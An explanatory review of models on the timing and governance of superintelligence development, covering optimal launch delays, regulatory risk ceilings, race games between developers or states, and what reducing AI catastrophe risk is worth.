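The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

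| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. Fast progress soon lowers the risk to the cut-off, and when progress is very slow, people gain little from waiting and keep dying in the meantime.

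When safety research progresses slowly, the optimal delay is sensitive to the discount rate and the quality of life after launch. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent raises the optimal delay from zero to 29 years, because the centuries of extra life count for less. If life after launch is also twice as good as life now, the optimal delay is zero again.

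All these delays are calculated for people who know how fast the risk is falling. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and people expect it to fall by 10 percent a year, so they wait 9.4 years to launch, when they expect it to be 19 percent. If the risk actually falls by 1 percent a year, it is still 46 percent at launch, and about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves future generations for later work. Someone who gives them full weight would use a hazard rate closer to Binder's and accept much less risk. In the paper's online discussion, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not argue that the paper's narrower view is the correct one.

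### A short pause at the right moment

In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom lets the speed of safety progress change over time. Before the AI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with the research. He therefore assumes that progress from that point is very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about a year, moderate for several years and very slow after that.

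For example, suppose the launch risk is 50 percent when the system is ready, then falls at 90 percent a year for four months, 50 percent a year for the next twelve, and 10 percent a year after that. People should launch once the risk is below a cut-off, which is 1, 3 and 19 percent at these three rates. The risk is 23 percent after four months and 12 percent after sixteen. At sixteen months, progress slows to 10 percent a year and the cut-off rises from 3 to 19 percent, so people should launch then. If progress had been a steady 10 percent a year, they would have waited 9.4 years and launched at a higher risk.

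This is why Bostrom favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on a burst of progress that he expects but nobody has observed.

He also considers people who do not know how dangerous the finished system is. The initial risk is one of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, all equally likely, and the system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its current risk. A single initial test would lower the average risk estimate from 50 to 20 percent if the system passed and raise it to 80 percent if it failed. The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to test results rather than a date set in advance. But this version still assumes that the speed of safety progress is known.

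Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, drive development to less careful countries, or let unused computing power build up, leading to a sudden leap afterwards. He is less worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because that pause ends when a rival catches up.

### Two promises and an unknown

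In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan represents such a lead by a fixed limit on delay; a separate paper by Gan models the race itself. A regulator makes two promises about the takeoff period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The first, the risk ceiling, is that the combined hazard rate of all frontier companies will never exceed 4.92 percent a month. The second, the deadline, is that AI will reach every level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The regulator has to choose its rule before it knows how productive safety research is.

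In the model, a lab going at full speed uses 45 percent of its computing power for customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power used for capability research doubles the speed of that research. AI also does more of the research as it improves, so by the end of the period the same amount of computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

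The hazard rate is

h = (m + n × speed of progress) × e^(−Z).

Here m is the state risk of operating the current AI, n is the transition risk of each further unit of capability, and Z is the stock of safety knowledge. Both m and n rise with capability. A month of safety research at its usual share of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Returns diminish steeply, so if the lab moves all its computing power to safety, twenty times the usual amount, it learns only 2.7 times as fast.

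Binder's comparison has a counterpart here. If the lab pauses briefly and then continues exactly as before, the pause lowers the total risk when

knowledge gained per month × cumulative hazard still ahead > state risk per month of the current AI.

At the start, the left side is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and the right side is 0.002, so a month of delay is very valuable. Later, the current AI is itself dangerous and less hazard is left to reduce, so after 15.9 months, pausing does more harm than good.

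For any given productivity of safety research, the rule determines the whole path of capability, knowledge and hazard, and only the catastrophe is random. The productivity is deeply uncertain, and the regulator can rule out only values below some minimum. Under a fixed plan, more productive research always lowers the hazard, so a plan that meets both promises at the minimum productivity also meets them at every higher value.

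### Why the regulator needs a minimum

Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final AI would be 2.82 a month, which makes a catastrophe within one month 94 percent likely. That rate is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. At the productivity that Gan fits to the scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab does nothing but safety research. The lab therefore needs at least 17.2 months, and it has 30 before the deadline.

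At half the fitted productivity of safety research, the same halvings take 34 months, and at a quarter they take 69. The time grows without limit as productivity approaches zero. A regulator therefore can't promise to meet both the ceiling and the deadline unless it can rule out any productivity below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. No rule can avoid this minimum, and it would be higher if any computing power went to developing the AI.

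### Learning first, then replaying development

Gan then describes a policy that comes close to the minimum. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, and its AI gets no more capable. By then, the lab's computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original 18-month development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half and put the remaining seven eighths into safety. Every level of capability arrives exactly a year later than it would have on the original schedule.

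This "learn-then-replay" policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value, which is 21 percent above the theoretical minimum. Most of the gap comes from transition risk, which the minimum leaves out. Transition risk doubles the final hazard when the lab develops at full pace, so the lab needs one more halving to offset it. Gan's results don't show whether some other policy would work if productivity could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.69 of the fitted value.

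The table compares three versions of the policy. In the cheapest, the lab learns for only 7.5 months and then gives 40 percent of its computing power to safety.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Catastrophe risk at the fitted productivity | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
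| 12 months of learning, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
| Cheapest version for a minimum of 1 | 1 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

At full speed, the catastrophe risk is 75 percent at the fitted research productivity and would be about 88 percent if productivity were only 0.69. At that lower productivity, the policy in the top row leaves a risk of 8 percent. The usual comparison of 8 with 75 percent therefore understates the improvement.

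Customers get nothing for 30 months under that policy, yet they lose only 13 percent of the total services over five years, because growing computing power makes the later years far more valuable. This total also doesn't account for whether anyone survives to use the services. If it were weighted by the chance of survival, it would probably be higher under the policy than at full speed too.

The low risk comes from the policy, not the ceiling. A hazard of 4.92 percent a month for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe without ever exceeding the ceiling. Under learn-then-replay, the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time and reaches it only at the end. A limit on cumulative hazard would control the total risk directly.

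### Judgments in place of measurements

Besides the 18 months and the 75 percent risk, Gan takes three other judgments from the AI Futures Project's worked example: there are three frontier companies, a rival would need a year to catch up, and the risk would be 40 percent if outside assessors limited how much danger each company could create.

The fitted productivity comes from the last of these. Gan treats the assessors' regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share. To cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, such a pause has to lower the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, which gives the figure of 8.3 percent a month. But the original judgment was about a system of regulation, not research, and Gan calls the translation a modelling assumption.

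Gan chooses most of the other inputs for illustration, including the equal split between state and transition risk at full speed. Gan also chooses the ceiling, setting it so that a lab that slows down just enough to stay within it falls exactly a year behind at the fitted productivity. Divided among three companies, the ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month each, close to the 1 percent in the AI Futures Project's example.

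The two bounds don't depend on the 75 percent risk at full speed, but only because Gan scales the ceiling in proportion to that risk. If the risk were 5 percent, the ceiling would be 0.18 percent a month and the bounds would still be 0.57 and 0.69. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the bounds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, and five-year services are 43 percent lower under the policy.

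The bound of 0.69 is a fraction of a guessed value. In terms researchers might test, it means that a month of safety research at its usual share would have to remove at least 5.8 percent of all later hazard. For any rule to work, the figure would have to be at least 4.8 percent. Nobody has measured safety research this way, and Gan concludes that better evidence would make the promises possible and less demanding.

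### If safety knowledge goes out of date

Learn-then-replay works only if research on an early AI still protects people from a much stronger one. If half of the knowledge becomes useless over the takeoff period, the lowest research productivity at which the policy works rises from 0.69 to 1.07. Even a regulator that could rule out every productivity below the fitted value could not then rely on the policy.

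There is reason to pause later if old knowledge loses its value or if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. Gan tests both with a 12-month pause in which the computing power of the lab's capability researchers goes to safety research. The lab then resumes its original path, and safety gets its usual share again.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
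|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A late pause is clearly better only when both conditions hold, and even then it lowers the risk by just 3 percentage points. This counts against Bostrom's advice to hurry first but doesn't refute it, because the burst of progress he expects could be much larger than a tripling.

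### When safety research is weak

A ceiling can increase the total risk if the regulator is wrong about the minimum. Suppose safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan's fit and the risk at full speed is still 75 percent. A lab that slows down to obey the ceiling falls up to 52 months behind, and the total risk rises to 95 percent because the hazard, though lower, lasts for many more months.

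A regulator could instead fix how the lab divides its computing power, for example 25 percent for safety and 8 percent for capability research. The delay is then a year however productive safety research is, but the risk depends on that productivity. If safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value, this rule lowers the risk from 75 to 60 percent. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk to 80 percent, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous AI.

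Even then, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by about 5 percentage points. The lab has four times as much computing power when it resumes, so it passes through the most dangerous levels faster and accumulates less state risk. This result assumes that transition risk rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the benefit. Bostrom sees this danger in letting unused computing power build up.

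## Does a shared catastrophe restrain competing developers?

Gan's regulator can order every company to wait. Without such a regulator, a developer that waits may lose its lead to a rival whose AI could cause the catastrophe anyway. But the catastrophe would destroy whatever the developer hoped to win by racing. Game theory can help work out which consideration prevails. Game theorists usually predict a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be disastrous for every player, and a game can have several equilibria.

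Published models disagree about whether a greater danger makes competing developers more careful.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the capabilities and whether a disaster occurs are random. The model has no calendar time and so no hazard rate.

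Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team does not care which team succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

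s = μ/(e × n),

or the teams take full precautions if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety.

If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. Accepting defeat would give it s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e before the second team would rather overtake, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow.

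The table gives the risk of disaster when μ is 2, meaning the gap between the most and least capable possible teams is twice what a team gains by dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

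Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to skimp on safety. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is slightly lower with five teams (4.0 percent) than with two (4.7 percent), because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five is rarely weak.

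A worse disaster restrains these teams, although the formulas don't show this because they fix the value of disaster at 0. Enmity, e, is how much a team loses if a rival succeeds divided by how much it loses in a disaster, with both losses measured relative to its own success. Suppose a team's own success is worth 100, a rival's success 50 and a disaster 0, so that e is 0.5. If the disaster is worth −100 instead, e falls to 50/200, or 0.25. With five teams and public capabilities, this lowers the risk from 45 to 27 percent.

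*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how market structure affects a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads the industry to spend a larger share on speed, which makes the race both faster and more dangerous.

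They also find a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A cap on computing power could therefore make one market safer and another more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can each help in some environments.

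### When a firm can see its rival stop

Unlike the previous two models, the one in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets a developer see a rival slow down and then respond. The paper opens with remarks from the January 2026 World Economic Forum, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

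Two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate h is a known function of the leader's technology and drops to zero once both firms have stopped. The danger is therefore a pure transition risk, as if disaster lay at some unknown level of technology that the leader might cross. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the only random events are the disaster and any deliberate randomising by the firms.

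Suppose one firm has already stopped. By continuing, the other raises all its future profits by some percentage a year and risks losing them at the rate h, so it should stop once h exceeds that percentage. This comparison gives two bounds on how far the more advanced firm will go:

- The upper bound is the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to stop at once. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and no longer has any reason to continue. Neither firm therefore goes further in any equilibrium.
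- The lower bound is the point at which a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never left the starting line. The last firm still active gains at least as much from continuing as a monopolist would, so it goes at least that far.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, either of two evenly matched firms can raise its profits by 80 percent a year by continuing alone. Better technology accounts for 30 percentage points of this, and customers taken from the rival account for the other 50. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows continuously by 40 percent a year. The table uses these values and adds the point at which the firms would stop if they acted as a single firm.

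| | Year in which development stops | Hazard rate at that point | Chance of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms acting as one | 1.0 | 30% | 22% |
| Lower bound for competitors | 1.9 | 43% | 44% |
| Upper bound for competitors | 3.5 | 80% | 78% |

The difference arises because a firm that advances alone takes customers from its rival. When both firms advance together, neither gains customers from the other, so their profits grow by only 30 percent a year. A pair acting as one would therefore stop when the hazard reached 30 percent a year. In one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, in which one firm is expected to stop first, the competitors continue to the upper bound. If relative position mattered twice as much, the upper bound would be 4.7 years and the risk would be 94 percent.

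A greater danger restrains these firms, but only weakly, because they count only their own profits. If the hazard starts at 40 percent a year instead of 20, the upper bound falls from 3.5 to 1.7 years, and the total risk at that point falls from 78 to 63 percent. The danger restrains them only through the probability of disaster, since they would lose the same profits whether a disaster ended the industry or humanity.

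### Slow news and distrust

A firm might not notice for some time that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh model this lag as a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing.

In their example, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent. The discount rate is 10 percent a year. The hazard rate is 1 a year, so the chance of disaster within the first year is 63 percent. The firm's possible futures have the following values, measured in years of current profit.

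| Course of events | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The firm stops now, and its rival notices after a year on average | 4.7 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops now, and its rival never notices | 0.7 |

Stopping first is better than racing forever if the competitor learns of it soon enough, which in this example means an average delay of less than 15 years. With a longer delay, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, although both would be far better off if both stopped. A company would probably notice much sooner than that if its main competitor stopped, so slow news alone seems unlikely to cause disaster when the danger is this high.

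With faster news, each firm still prefers the other to stop first, so both may keep racing for a while. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under some conditions on profits and the hazard, the race ends in every equilibrium if news travels fast enough. The leader's average overshoot past the upper bound then shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. If the news takes two years on average, the example has three outcomes:

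- If each firm gives its rival less than a 9 percent chance of being rational, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may either stop at once or race until disaster.
- Above 17 percent, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. If each thinks the other equally likely to be rational or a fanatic, the chance is at most 4 percent.

Each firm therefore has to be more than 90 percent sure that its rival is a fanatic before racing until disaster becomes the only equilibrium. A lower hazard rate reduces this threshold, because racing is then less obviously suicidal. At a rate of 0.6 a year instead of 1, the threshold falls to 62 percent.

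These results describe how rational firms behave, and real fanatics would still be a danger. If each firm has a 90 percent chance of being rational, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one is a fanatic. If one is, the race never ends and disaster is certain.

Faster news can also undermine restraint. Suppose the firms plan to stop on the same day, but each gives the other only an 8 percent chance of being rational. If news is slow, a firm that waits for proof before stopping faces the risk for a long time, so it does better to stop as planned. If the average delay is shorter than about 2.3 years, the added risk is small enough that a firm would rather wait for proof, and the plan fails. Once the delay is below about seven months, a firm does better by stopping first, and restraint becomes possible again.

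### When stopping leaves the danger in place

Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a state risk, which continues after both firms stop. A firm then faces the current hazard whatever it does, and by continuing it adds only the increase. It should stop when

percentage gain in profit per year ≤ yearly increase in h / (discount rate + h).

Suppose another year of development raises profits by 15 percent and permanently adds 1 percentage point to the yearly hazard, and the discount rate is 5 percent. If the hazard is now 1 percent a year, the right side is 0.01/(0.05 + 0.01), or about 17 percent, so the firm stops. If the hazard is already 5 percent a year, the right side is 0.01/(0.05 + 0.05), or 10 percent, and the firm continues because it has less expected future profit to lose. A higher existing hazard therefore prolongs the race, the opposite of what happens with transition risk.

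*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh finished in September 2026, models a state risk that firms can escape, because safety research can catch up with capability. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its capability, from a full pause to a maximum speed. A safety threshold rises steadily at a fraction g of that maximum. The hazard is zero while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is positive and lasts until the threshold catches up, even if both firms pause. Once the firms have chosen their speeds, only the date of the disaster is random.

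The paper compares racing at full speed with pacing, in which the firms advance exactly as fast as the threshold. Let a be the yearly percentage by which a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits, and b the percentage by which its rival's lowers them. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, then

- pacing is an equilibrium if h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b),
- racing is an equilibrium if h ≤ (1 − g)a.

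Pacing slows the growth of both firms' profits by (1 − g)(a − b) and removes the hazard h. Below the first cutoff, the lost growth outweighs the gain in safety, so even two firms that trusted each other completely would race. The second cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth at the rate (1 − g)a without a matching slowdown from its rival.

For example, let a be 40 percent and b 30 percent.

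| Speed of safety progress, as a share of the maximum speed of development | Pacing is an equilibrium at a hazard of at least | Racing is an equilibrium at a hazard of at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% a year | 20% a year |
| 75% | 2.5% a year | 10% a year |
| 90% | 1% a year | 4% a year |

Between the two cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. If safety progresses at half the maximum speed, the hazard is 10 percent a year, and the discount rate is 12 percent, then pacing is worth 14 years of current profit to each firm, while racing is worth only 8. Racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down alone falls behind without ending the danger. The firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing, and this threat is credible because racing is an equilibrium.

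A greater hazard and faster safety research both favour pacing, but only if the firms are not already too far ahead of safety research. With the same numbers, two firms above the threshold prefer racing to pausing together unless safety research can catch up in less than about 4.3 years.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, each firm deploys its AI after a fixed lag and keeps it hidden until then. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. The amount of secrecy possible before pacing breaks down depends on the hazard. The table again assumes that safety progresses at half the maximum speed.

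| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% a year | 6 months |
| 6% a year | 11 months |
| 10% a year | 4.5 years |
| 20% a year or more | Any length |

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators monitor their unreleased systems. In the calculation, those systems are harmless until deployment. If a company's internal AI could cause the disaster before release, hidden progress would be dangerous as well as giving the company a lead.

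Firms in the model know exactly where the threshold is and how fast it rises, so the model probably exaggerates how well real firms can judge the danger. It may also understate real firms' willingness to pace, because the model's firms lose only profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they cared about society's losses.

### A cost that cancels out

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in its version of May 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two states race to deploy AGI, and their choices depend only on the current level of its randomly moving value, V. The state that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability p, the AI is misaligned and both states suffer a loss D. Otherwise, the second state receives a share k of V, and the first receives the rest. Their expected payoffs are

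leader: (1 − p)(1 − k)V − pD − I,

follower: (1 − p)kV − pD.

A state would rather lead than follow once the leader's payoff is larger. The term pD appears in both, so it cancels, and what remains is

V > I / ((1 − p)(1 − 2k)).

The severity of the catastrophe, D, does not affect this threshold. The probability p does, because a state that is likely to cause a disaster is less likely to collect the prize.

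The leader breaks even only if its own payoff is above zero, which requires

V > (I + pD) / ((1 − p)(1 − k)).

Between these two values of V, each state deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more by following. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the loser gets nothing, it exists for any D above zero. If the loser gets a share, D has to be larger than kI/((1 − 2k)p). (The paper states this condition differently, apparently through a slip in the algebra.)

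Suppose deployment reduces a state's payoff by 10, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, and the loser gets nothing. A planner who adds both states' payoffs counts D twice and so waits longest.

| Loss to each state in a catastrophe, D | States deploy once V exceeds | The leader breaks even at | A planner for both states deploys at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 122 | 233 |
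| 10,000 | 11 | 1,122 | 2,233 |

A worse catastrophe does not change whether developers race, but it makes the race more wasteful. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire survives. The loss pD then appears only in the attacker's payoff, so the attacker's threshold would rise with D. When D is 1,000, it would be 122 instead of 11.

The catastrophe can even speed up the race if each state believes that its own AI is safer. Leading then has an added benefit of D times the difference in risk. If D is 1,000 and a state puts its own risk at 8 percent and its rival's at 10 percent, the benefit is 20, twice the cost of deployment. The state would therefore deploy an AI with no economic value just to prevent its rival from going first. Both states can hold this belief at the same time, although at most one can be right.

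Tan therefore expects little from a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts people to the danger. It would raise estimates of D, but D cancels, so it would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs. However, a warning shot might also raise estimates of p. If p rose from 10 to 50 percent for both states, the threshold for deployment would rise from 11 to 20. This would restrain them somewhat, but far too little when the break-even point is in the hundreds or thousands.

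### Liability and prize-sharing

The loss from a catastrophe cancels only if both states bear it equally. The first of Tan's two remedies makes the deploying state bear more. Before deployment, that state would deposit collateral with an independent custodian, and would lose it if it deployed an unsafe AI. The follower pays nothing, so the expected loss of the deposit doesn't cancel. If the loser gets no share of the prize, a deposit of D raises the threshold for deployment to the leader's original break-even point, and a deposit of 2D raises it to the planner's threshold.

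Tan acknowledges that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe (2D). Smaller deposits would still raise the threshold, and 2D could be a practical target for disasters that people would survive.

The size of the deposit also depends on when the state loses it. The formula behind 2D assumes that the state forfeits the deposit only if the AI turns out to be misaligned, which has a 10 percent probability in the example. Nobody could collect after an extinction, so Tan proposes that a state should forfeit the deposit whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate. A state that planned to do this would be certain to lose the money, so a deposit one tenth as large would deter it equally well, or 200 instead of 2,000 when D is 1,000. A court or custodian would have to be able to enforce the forfeiture against a state that had just acquired the most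 powerful technology in the world.

The other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser received half of V, neither state would have any reason to go first. The share that delays deployment until the planner's threshold is

k = pD / (I + 2pD),

which is 33 percent when D is 100, 48 percent when it is 1,000 and 49.8 percent when it is 10,000. The more there is to lose, the closer the split has to be to equal. Tan suggests a treaty version of the windfall clause, an existing proposal to redistribute exceptionally large profits from AI. Such a treaty has a problem of its own. The model assumes that the winner could dominate the loser completely, and a state in that position could refuse to pay. The promise would be least credible in the very race it was meant to prevent.

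### Whether the rival would hold back too

RAND Corporation researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also model two players racing towards AGI, but find that restraint can be stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes their game as starting as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. If the misalignment risk outweighs the advantage of moving first, it becomes a coordination game, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

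Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. The RAND players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's states are already in it and treat the rival's acceleration as given. But the same payoffs can produce either result. In the example with D at 1,000, if V is 50, leading is worth −65 and following −100, so a state that expects its rival to deploy should deploy first. If neither deploys, both get 0, so a state that is confident its rival will hold back has no reason to deploy.

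Suppose a state thinks there is a probability q that its rival will hold back if it does, and that otherwise the rival will deploy at once. If the loser gets nothing, waiting is worth −(1 − q)pD. This is better than deploying when

q > ((1 − p)V − I) / (pD).

Now D matters. It drops out only if q is exactly zero.

| Loss to each state, D | Confidence needed if the loser gets nothing | Confidence needed if the loser gets a quarter of V |
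|---|---|---|
| 100 | No level is enough | No level is enough |
| 1,000 | 35% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 3.5% | 1.3% |

The larger the catastrophe, the less a state needs to trust its rival before it is willing to wait. At a loss of 100, deployment is profitable in itself, so trust makes no difference. This simplified calculation leaves out any later chance to deploy, but the pattern agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's results, in which firms also need less trust when the hazard is higher.

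The comparison also depends on assumptions about when the rival would deploy and what the loser receives. If the rival would deploy only after a delay, waiting may still reduce the danger, since Tan assumes that AI becomes safer the longer people study it. The model omits this benefit because it compares a state that deploys now with one whose rival deploys now. In the table, giving the loser a quarter of the prize reduces the confidence needed by more than half, and lower enmity has a similar effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

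| Model | Can a rival see restraint and respond? | Does the danger continue if only one developer stops? | What does the loser get? | Effect of a greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | Yes, it depends on the winner | 1 − e | More precautions |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, at once or after a delay | Yes, until the rival stops | Lower profits | An earlier stop, or a later one if the hazard outlasts development |
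| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Yes, at once or after a lag | Yes, if the rival goes beyond the safety threshold | Lower profits | More pacing |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | No, the rival deploys regardless | Yes, in full | Nothing, or a share k | None from a larger loss, unless a state thinks its own AI is safer |

The value of transparency depends on what the developers learn. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about capabilities raises the risk, because the teams in their model can use it only to decide how much to reduce safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information about whether a rival has stopped usually helps, because the other firm can stop in response. Tan expects monitoring to slow a race while both states are far from AGI but to speed it up near the end, when the state that is behind sees that it is about to lose. A monitoring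 agreement that reported only whether each developer was keeping to an agreed pace, and not exactly how close it was to AGI, might therefore be safer than full disclosure, although none of these models tests such an agreement.

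## What is it worth to reduce the risk, and why might those who decide not pay?

Competing developers accept more danger than a planner would. To measure the gap, economists need a price for safety. They can estimate one from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, for example by buying smoke alarms, and from the higher wages people demand for dangerous jobs.

In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones starts from Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk would be worth about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for a decade. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount.

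Jones's main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. By the same reasoning, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of dying from AI. That is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, Jones suggests that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

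The $100,000 is what people alive today would pay to protect their own lives. It includes nothing for anyone born later.

### How much spending is worthwhile

Jones's model has a single dangerous period followed by a one-time risk of extinction. Without any safety spending, the risk is p₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and each year's worth of GDP removes a fraction ξ of whatever removable risk is left:

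remaining risk = (1 − φ)p₀ + φp₀ × (1 − ξ)^(years of GDP spent).

People should spend on reducing the risk until the consumption they give up is worth as much as the lives they expect to save. With the central values of p₀ = 1 percent, φ = 0.5, ξ = 0.5, γ = 2 and a period of ten years, they should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Over the decade this adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and removes two thirds of the removable risk.

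| Change from the central values | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
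| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |

Optimal spending in the model falls to zero quite abruptly. With the other values unchanged, it is zero if the initial risk is below about 0.24 percent, or if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable risk.

Jones then runs 10 million Monte Carlo simulations, drawing most of the inputs from wide ranges.

| Range of initial risk, and whose lives count | Average best spending | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
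|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2%, people alive today | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| 0 to 2%, plus one future generation | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| 0 to 10%, people alive today | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

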